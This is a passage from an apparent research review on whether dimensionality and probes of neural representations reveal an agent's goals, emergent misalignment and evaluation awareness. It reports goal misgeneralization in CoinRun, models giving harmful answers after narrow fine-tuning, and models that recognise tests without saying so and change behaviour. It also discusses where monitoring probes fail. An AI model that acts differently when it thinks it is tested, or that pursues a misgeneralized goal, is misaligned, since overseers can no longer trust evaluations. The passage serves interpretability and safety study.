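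Measures that emphasize large variances are particularly vulnerable. Suppose the easy feature has one direction with 50% of the variance, the hard feature has one with 5%, and 45 other directions have 1% each. The participation ratio is 3.9. Removing the hard feature lowers it to 3.5. Reducing the easy feature's variance by a fifth changes the ratio more, raising it to 4.9, even though the network can still do both tasks.

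Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because most directions in such a network are irrelevant to its output. For the same reason, although language models answered science questions equally well without their top 50 directions, counting every weaker direction equally would mostly add noise.

Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme example of how a system can use information correctly at every step while no simple decoder can read it. Such computation is generally slow, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use more readable formats.

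### Adding one variable to a hundred

Some arithmetic shows how a newly learned variable would affect the spectrum. Take a model whose representations vary along 100 independent directions, with variance 1 in each, so that the participation ratio is 100. The model then learns to recognize a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is a legal contract, and represents it along a new perpendicular direction. If this direction has variance v, the ratio becomes

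PR = (100 + v)² / (100 + v²)

Let the points for "yes" and "no" lie 5 units apart. If a share p of the inputs has the property, then

v = 25 × p × (1 − p)

so the variance depends on which inputs the researcher uses.

| Share of inputs with the property | Variance v | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2475 | 100.4 | 100.6 |
| About 4% | 1 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
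| 50% | 6.25 | 81.2 | 95.4 |

The model is the same in every row. The new knowledge barely changes the participation ratio when most of the texts are ordinary, but lowers it by nearly a fifth when half are contracts. It can never raise the ratio by more than 1, and it lowers the ratio once the property is present in more than about 9% of the inputs.

A balanced set of inputs makes the change easier to see, but building one requires knowing which property to look for. Even then, the result would not identify the property. The final spectrum would be the same if the model had started with 101 directions of variance 1 and one had grown to 6.25 for an unrelated reason, such as the model representing text length more strongly.

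Intrinsic dimension would not detect a yes-or-no variable, because such a variable splits the cloud into two copies without adding a coordinate to either. The true intrinsic dimension stays at 100 however many inputs have the property.

### What a rotation can hide

Rotating the representations does not change their spectrum, so the spectrum cannot identify the new property. For some purposes, this invariance is an advantage. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) considers rotating a language model's hidden representations and adjusting the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. A number that describes the model rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates should then stay the same too. Many transformers allow any such rotation, but those that use LayerNorm allow only rotations that preserve the average across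 units.

The spectral measures pass this test, but parallel analysis, a common method for deciding how many principal directions to keep, does not. It shuffles each unit's activities separately across inputs, which destroys the correlations between units, and keeps the leading directions whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. The variances of individual units depend on the coordinates, so the threshold does too. In one of Karasan's controls, the number of directions kept changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the spectrum had not changed.

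If a layer's representation is rotated and the next layer's weights don't compensate, the network's behavior can change, but none of the dimensionality measures would. Suppose that a layer uses one direction to represent whether a picture shows a dog and another, with equal variance, to represent whether it was taken by day, and that the next layer reads only the dog direction. If a quarter turn swaps the two and the next layer's weights stay the same, the network will sort pictures by time of day instead of by whether they show a dog.

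## Whether dimensionality says anything about a model's goals

An agent can pursue the wrong objective without any change in the spectrum of its representations, just as a network can sort pictures by time of day instead of by animal. The wrong objective is harder to notice, because two objectives can produce identical behaviour until the environment changes.

### The coin at the right-hand end

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

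This is goal misgeneralization, like the delivery robot's trip to the broom cupboard. An agent that fell into every pit would show only a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by asking whether a goal-directed agent or a policy without a goal better explains the path the agent took. If the goal-directed explanation wins and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized. One can then compare candidate goals with Bayes' rule:

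P(coin | path) / P(right | path) = [P(path | coin) / P(path | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

*CoinRun* (2023) points out that "reach the coin" and "go right" are equivalent reward functions on the training levels. Any given path is equally likely under either goal, so the first ratio on the right-hand side is always 1. Observing the agent in training therefore never changes the odds between the two goals.

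Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) derive a general condition for this risk in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does badly on the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere can then pass. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved how the goal generalized. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere.

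### Equal counts for different goals

Suppose one agent represents its distance to the coin and another represents its distance to the right-hand wall. In training, the coin lies next to the wall, so the two distances are practically the same. If each agent represents its distance along one direction with variance 1, and ten other variables along one direction each with the same variance, both agents have a participation ratio of 11.

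On levels with the coin moved, the distance to the coin might vary more, say with variance 2. The first agent's ratio would then be 144/14, or about 10.3, while the second's would stay at 11. But these ratios don't show which agent has the coin as its goal, and the agents' behaviour on these levels would already have shown it. Both agents might also represent both distances and differ only in which one the next layer uses, in which case their spectra would match on every level.

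An unintended goal isn't always simpler than the intended one, so it may not need fewer dimensions. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn unintended goals partly because they are easier, but in one of their mazes the two candidate goals were equally simple. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Colour and shape could each take up one direction, in which case the number of dimensions would not show which goal the agent had learned.

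One agent can also contain more than one candidate goal. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location. A dimension count could not show which of them governs the agent's behavior.

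### Predicting goals from the training history

Researchers can partly predict an agent's goals in new environments without looking inside the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some had one goal object throughout training, and others had a second one in a later stage. The main analysis covers 108 such agents. In each of 276 test environments, an agent faced a pair of objects 100 times. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that the agent had never seen.

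Nothing in training required consistent choices between these pairs. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a single score per agent and predicting

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The agent is equally likely to pick either object when their scores are equal, and it picks A about 88% of the time when A's score is 2 higher. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs left out.

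Shape usually mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. As a result, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model tracks a few variables and adjusts them at each simulated step to earn more reward. It predicts the preferences well, which suggests that a few quantities are enough to describe what these agents pursue. But those quantities model behaviour, so they do not show that the networks' representations are low-dimensional. An agent with few preferences could still represent its mazes in hundreds of directions. The method also needs a known training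 history and a list of features that might matter, which are much harder to supply for a language model.

### Reading plans and goals from a network's activity

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to find plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, the probes used the agent's activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did this far better than probes given only the board, so the agent itself had computed much of this information.

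To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues added the probes' vectors to its activity. They built levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent take the long one. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
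|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

They also probed 50 checkpoints from early training. The more accurately the probes decoded the plan, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had time to "think" before moving. Researchers can therefore use a probe to track how a planning ability develops during training, at least when they know what to probe for.

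Agents with different goals can make the same plan. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent whose goal is the coin would plan the same moves as one whose goal is the wall, so a probe for those moves would give the same reading for both.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's activity encodes the location of its goal. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, was asked to walk to a goal square on a grid written as text. A nonlinear probe read the contents of the squares from the model's activity with about 70% accuracy. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on 15-by-15 grids. A separate decoder for the planned moves seldom gave the exact path length but usually came close, so the activity also carries a rough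 measure of the remaining distance.

A linear probe scored only 39.1%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The probe's design could also explain the low score. Its inputs were the model's activity and a square's coordinates, and a linear probe can only add their contributions. It therefore ranks the squares as likely goal positions in much the same order for every grid. A linear probe trained to output the goal's row and column might have done better.

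After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Editing a single layer at the positions the probes read did not change the model's behavior, so these experiments do not show whether the model uses the information there.

The prompt had also specified which square was the goal. Finding that square in the model's activity shows that the model encoded its location, which a model heading somewhere else would probably do too. This model did sometimes head for other objects. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it.

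*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such searches are misguided because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. In its experiment, a classifier given the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks did no better than chance at telling which of two tasks each had learned. This is good evidence against reading goals from raw weights, but weaker evidence against reading them from activity, because the Sokoban probes worked within one trained network, where the arrangement is fixed.

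### How many directions a character takes up

A language model's goals may depend on the character it is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions such characters span. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a spy, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's activity in a middle layer over up to 1,200 responses per role to get a vector for that role. Some roles had two vectors, one for responses fully in character and one for responses that still mentioned being an AI.

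| Model | Role vectors | Principal directions needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The first direction was similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the models' ordinary assistant character lay near the consultant end. Repeating the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles also gave a low-dimensional space with an assistant-like first direction.

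In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found a comparable structure in Qwen 2.5-7B. They built a vector for each of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, and compared how the vectors relate to one another with how the same traits relate in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The correlation was 0.77, and the two dominant directions matched social warmth and intellectual competence.

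These counts describe averages, so they can miss variation among single responses. Suppose that a direction has variance 12 across single responses but the same average in every role. Averaging 1,200 independent responses reduces its variance to 0.01, which is tiny compared with a variance of 1 along a direction that separates the roles. Averaging could therefore hide a tendency that appears only in certain situations, such as deceiving a user when the stakes are high. Geng and colleagues reduced the variation further by keeping only responses that strongly expressed one end of a scale.

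The analysis also misses any trait that doesn't vary across the listed roles, however clearly the model represents it. Lu and colleagues drew up their list with the help of a language model and say it is probably incomplete. In ordinary conversations, the directions they found accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activity, though much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. The counts of 4, 8 and 19 are therefore better read as the number of directions that separate these averaged roles than as the dimensionality of a model's character.

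A comparison within one model family is more relevant to monitoring. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma model's responses through its base version, which had only been pretrained. The top three directions were nearly the same in both versions, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Some of this agreement is to be expected because both versions read the same text. But if post-training mainly moves a model to a new place in an existing space of characters, the number of directions in that space could stay the same while the model's character changes.

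The position along the first direction proved useful. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end made the model more likely to adopt other identities, and keeping the activity within its normal range along that direction reduced harmful responses. Both interventions rely on a direction that the researchers had identified using labelled roles.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

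In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the same effect in models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

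A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training pushes the model into a broadly coherent "evil" persona, which then appears in other contexts (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). If this is right, emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for an internal sign that a model's goals have changed.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues claimed to have found a transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during training. They produced the misaligned behaviour with a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights that can change a layer's output along only one direction. They reported that this direction turned sharply at the transition.

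In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. To detect a turn at a given step, they subtracted the adapter's position at that step from its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between the two differences is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back.

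The model became broadly misaligned. The cosine jumped at about step 200 of the first phase, but the jump did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur when the model became misaligned again. Peaks and troughs appeared throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues found no reproducible transition that predicts the onset of misalignment. They studied one model and mostly one dataset, so a sharp transition may still occur in other models or datasets, but it would be unsafe to build a monitor that relies on one.

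They also nearly reported a false result. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and even prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the lengths matched. Differences in answer length could also distort measurements of dimensionality.

Other evidence points to a more gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment mostly rose in step with the fall in the logarithm of the training loss. The onset could still be sudden, because the loss itself can drop quickly. The paper also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

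Measures of dimensionality could miss such a shared shift. If fine-tuning added exactly the same vector to every representation, subtracting the average would remove it and leave the spectrum unchanged. The distances between points would also stay the same, and so would the intrinsic dimension estimated from them. Real shifts vary somewhat from prompt to prompt, so they would have some effect on these measures, but the effect would be smaller the more uniformly the model's character changed. Tracking the average representation would be a better test. The dispute, meanwhile, concerns the path of an adapter's weights, and neither side's result shows that the dimensionality of representations rises or falls when a model becomes misaligned.

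### A decoder for the pursued objective

A more direct test could follow the one Bernardi and colleagues ran on brain recordings. They asked whether a decoder for a hidden context, trained on some images, also worked on others. Researchers could likewise train a decoder to read which objective an agent is pursuing in some environments and test it in environments of another kind. If it still worked, the agent would represent its objective in an abstract format.

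No study described here has run this test in full, though several have done parts of it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used linear probes on a transformer trained to predict the behaviour of agents with changing subgoals. The probes could decode the current subgoal, although the training data never stated it. Probes near the output became less accurate once the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps, so a drop in probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped representing a goal. The subgoals belonged to the agents in the data, and the experiment used a single grid world.

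*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of robot controllers that follow written instructions, comes closer to separating the goal from the setting. The researchers kept a scene the same, changed which of six objects the robot was told to pick up, and trained separate probes for the object and the scene. But the object labels were based on the instruction, so a robot that understood the instruction and then reached for something else would get the same label as one that obeyed.

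A full test would need labels based on what the agent does. Researchers would have to train agents with different objectives and confirm each agent's objective on levels where the objectives lead to different moves, for instance by moving the coin. The decoder would then have to identify the objective on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. Both objectives lead to the same moves there, so a decoder that only reads the next move would fail.

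One way to vary the objective is to train a single agent that is sometimes rewarded for reaching the coin and sometimes for reaching the right-hand wall. The agent should have to infer the current objective from recent rewards, as the monkeys in Bernardi et al. inferred their context, because if the game displayed the objective, a decoder could simply read the display. Moments when the agent pursues the wrong objective would be especially informative, because they would show whether the decoder tracks the agent's aim or the objective being rewarded.

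An ordinary agent does not switch goals, so testing this kind of agent requires many that were trained separately. Brown and Young's collection would be a good start, since they measured each agent's preferences and recorded its training. However, separate networks can encode the same variable in different directions, so the agents should probably all start from one partly trained network. Also, if coin-seekers trained with scattered coins and wall-seekers did not, a decoder could detect the difference in training instead of the difference in goals. Ideally, the agents would have trained on the same levels and ended up with different goals because of their random seeds.

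Even a decoder that passed could only identify objectives included in its labels. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was moving right or heading for any tall wall that faced left, and their further experiments favoured moving right. A decoder trained on "coin" and "right" would have given a wall-seeking agent one of those two labels. Researchers would also need an intervention like the one in Sokoban to show that the agent uses the information the decoder reads.

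The same runs would be a fair test of dimensionality. Researchers could compute the effective rank at every checkpoint and check whether it distinguishes the models that will learn to seek the coin from the others earlier than a test with the coin moved does.

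## Whether dimensionality reveals a model's knowledge of its own situation

Situational knowledge is easier to label than an agent's objective, since two objectives can lead to the same moves. Researchers know which prompts come from tests and which from ordinary use, so they can look for the directions that separate the two and measure how much of the spectrum the distinction takes up.

### What a model can know about itself

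Situational knowledge covers facts about the model (such as which company trained it), inferences about the present moment, and the ability to act on both. The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine et al., 2024) tests all three with questions and tasks that have known answers.

Probing studies mostly use the part of SAD called Stages-Oversight, in which the model has to judge whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, describes it as 400 items, half evaluation prompts and half deployment prompts. One prompt asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a project-planning technique. Stages-Oversight covers only evaluation awareness, and much less is known about how models represent the rest of their situation.

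Evaluation awareness is common in current frontier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice.

### A direction that separates tests from conversations

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes to find this distinction inside a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, but one prompt in each pair tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it it is talking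 to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they subtracted the evaluator version's representation from the user version's and averaged the differences over the 16 pairs to get a single direction. A new prompt's score is its position along that direction.

They then scored real conversations and prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. They measured the separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every conversation scores above every test prompt. In each of the six models, the best layer exceeded 0.7, and a comparison with random directions indicated that the separation was specific to this direction.

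The paired prompts match in topic, style and length, so none of these should have shaped the direction. But the conversations and the MASK prompts differ in all three, and any difference that lies along the direction will affect the scores. At several layers, especially in the OLMo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that real conversations tended to score as more test-like than the tests. This would not happen if the direction tracked only whether the model was being tested.

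The models almost never mentioned being tested. Another language model rated 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the responses scored 0, though the rater was instructed to choose the lower rating when in doubt. The internal score poorly predicted which prompts would draw a mention of testing. Its correlation with the rating did not exceed 0.19 in any layer, and in four of the six models the score did no better than a random direction.

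A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK government testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a prompt looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, the difference in style remained.

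Heidari and colleagues also added the direction to the activity of four models while the models were writing. Pushing towards the evaluator side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the three models with clear results, so the direction can influence what a model writes. But the direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it might simply make a model more likely to write about evaluation.

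### Where the distinction comes from

Heidari and colleagues used OLMo 3's public checkpoints to study when the direction forms. It already separated tests from conversations in the base models, before any post-training. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation and rotated the direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. The direction hardly changed after that, with similarities of at least 0.998 between all the later stages.

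*Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs* suggests that models learn to tell tests from deployment by pretraining on papers, articles and code about how developers build language models. The results for base models could also have a simpler explanation. Pretraining text contains both exam questions and conversations, and a model has to tell them apart to predict text well, whether or not it connects the difference with its own situation.

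The frequency of statements about being tested changes differently during training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model 444 harmful requests, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Fine-tuning raised this rate sharply, probably because the model was imitating another model's responses. In the sample that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked, 21% of those responses contained such remarks. Preference tuning cut the rate, and reinforcement learning raised it again by about half on average.

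Li and colleagues' measurements of effective rank in Tülu 3.1, which went through the same three kinds of training, allow a rough comparison.

| Stage | Direction for tests (OLMo 3) | Mentions of testing (OLMo 3) | Effective rank (Tülu 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Turns | Rise | Rises |
| Preference tuning | Stays the same | Fall | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning | Stays the same | Rise | Falls |

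If OLMo's effective rank changes as Tülu's does, it tracks neither the direction nor the mentions of testing. However, this comparison combines two models, and the fall in the third column may depend on the prompts. Mentions of testing in the larger OLMo model did not fall during preference tuning when Heidari and colleagues used MASK prompts.

### Larger models and earlier layers

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, applied it to the SAD items, and recorded how far the best AUROC lay from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, roughly as a power law. They excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow this trend, as anomalous and pointed to reports that Qwen's training data included some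 benchmarks.

Manek applied the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and the smooth trend disappeared. Two checks showed no sign that any of the models had memorized the SAD items. The last column of the table gives the best layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth.

| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 |
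| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 |

The strongest signal of all came from one of the smallest models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at 0.873.

In both families in the table, the best layer was near the end of the network in some smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on surface cues, which take many layers to become readable, while large ones encode the distinction more abstractly. The two earliest peaks fit surface cues better than abstract encoding. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so at a relative depth of 0.02 the input has passed through at most one layer. Representations at that point still depend mostly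 on individual words, and a difference in vocabulary between the two halves of SAD could produce the signal.

### Tests or the format of tests

Probes for evaluation awareness may detect the format of benchmark prompts. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or word problems, which people rarely send to a chatbot. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing only the chat template, the markers around a prompt, substantially changed the signal in one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

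*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in conversational form. One probe was trained on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, as in earlier work, and a second on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

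| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Format and context always matched in its training data, so it had the same problem as the decoder trained only on daytime pictures.

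Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that the model also represents context separately from format. But that probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, and each kind came from a different source or process, so it could have learned to recognize the sources. A stricter test would train a probe only on benchmark-style prompts and try it on conversational ones. The second probe also labelled none of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, which suggests that it had not learned to recognize tests in general.

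In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues extended the comparison to what models can report by asking 37 open-weight models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts dropped to chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

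When Nayan and colleagues had SAD prompts paraphrased in neutral language, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Yet a probe trained on the original wording still separated the rewritten prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even under harsher rewrites that lowered Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the rewrites make a model's answers less accurate but leave its internal representation intact.

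The probe's success shows that the signal survives rewording, but does not show that it is independent of format, as they also claim. They did not report how the probe performed when format and context were swapped, the condition in which the models themselves failed. The probe was also trained on SAD prompts, and directions built from separate pairs of prompts reached at most 0.86 on SAD. Part of the probe's 0.98 may therefore come from differences in subject matter between the two halves of SAD, which remain after paraphrasing.

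The objection still leaves a signal that is present before post-training, withstands paraphrase and can affect behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues added such a direction to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model labelled every deployment prompt in SAD as a test. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. It is still unclear whether the signal means "I am being tested" or "this resembles a benchmark". The difference matters because a model that reacted only to the resemblance would behave normally in a test built from realistic requests.

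### How little one direction adds

Like the legal contracts in the earlier calculation, a distinction between tests and real use can be readable along one direction and barely affect a total over thousands. The AUROC gives an idea of how small the effect is here. If the scores of tests and conversations are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart, then

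AUROC = 1 − H(d/√2)

where H(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. An AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a d of about 0.74. If half the prompts are tests, the gap between the averages then accounts for only 12% of the variance along the direction, and the other 88% comes from something else.

Suppose that a model's representations vary equally along 100 directions, and that training then separates tests from conversations along one of them. The participation ratio starts at 100 and changes as follows:

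| AUROC along the direction | Share of its variance due to the distinction | Participation ratio if half the prompts are tests | If 1% are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| 0.86 | 37% | 99.7 | 100.00 |
| 0.98 | 68% | 95.9 | 99.99 |

Effective rank grew two- to threefold during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo-2, which would hide changes of this size.

### More than one direction

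The evidence for a single direction partly reflects the method, because subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, however the model represents the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that evaluation awareness lies in a "relatively linear subspace", which could have several dimensions, and Heidari and colleagues leave methods that use several directions to future work. An AUROC of 0.7 is also consistent with the model representing some of the information elsewhere.

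The representation may also be curved. If a model represents how likely a prompt is to be artificial, prompts ranging from obviously real to obviously artificial could lie along an arc. Like the ring described earlier, an arc spans at least two linear dimensions, and a straight line between its ends does not pass through the uncertain cases in the middle.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore have an unremarkable probe score. The paper describes evaluation awareness as "at least three weakly-coupled axes", but these axes are not directions in a model's activity, and the comparison does not show how many directions the knowledge takes up within one model.

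That number could be measured. A researcher would collect K kinds of test, such as multiple-choice exams, staged emails and coding tasks, and match each with real requests in the same format. Subtracting the averages within each kind gives K difference vectors. If all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine similarity c, their participation ratio, calculated without subtracting their average, is

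K / [1 + (K − 1)c²]

With eight kinds of test, the value is 8 if the vectors are perpendicular, 2.9 if c is 0.5 and 1.2 if c is 0.9. A fall from 8 towards 1 over successive checkpoints would suggest that the model had begun to represent what the tests share instead of treating each kind as a separate case. Wójcik and colleagues saw a similar change in monkeys, whose neurons came to represent the same rule in the same way for different pairs of colours. The similarity of 0.998 in OLMo 3 is not evidence of such a change, because it compares one set of prompt pairs at different stages rather than different kinds of test at one stage.

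Averaging over too few prompts makes the vectors noisy, which lowers c and raises the count. A quirk that all the artificial prompts share, such as tidier spelling, would make the vectors parallel and lower the count, even in a model with no knowledge of tests.

The meaning of a change would also depend on which contrasts the researcher used. Suppose the researcher replaced the eight kinds of test with different situations, such as being tested, being trained and being monitored in use, and contrasted each with unmonitored use. A model that represented only whether someone was watching would have nearly parallel vectors, while a model that told the situations apart would need more directions. Growing situational knowledge would therefore raise the number of directions across these situations, but lower it across kinds of test.
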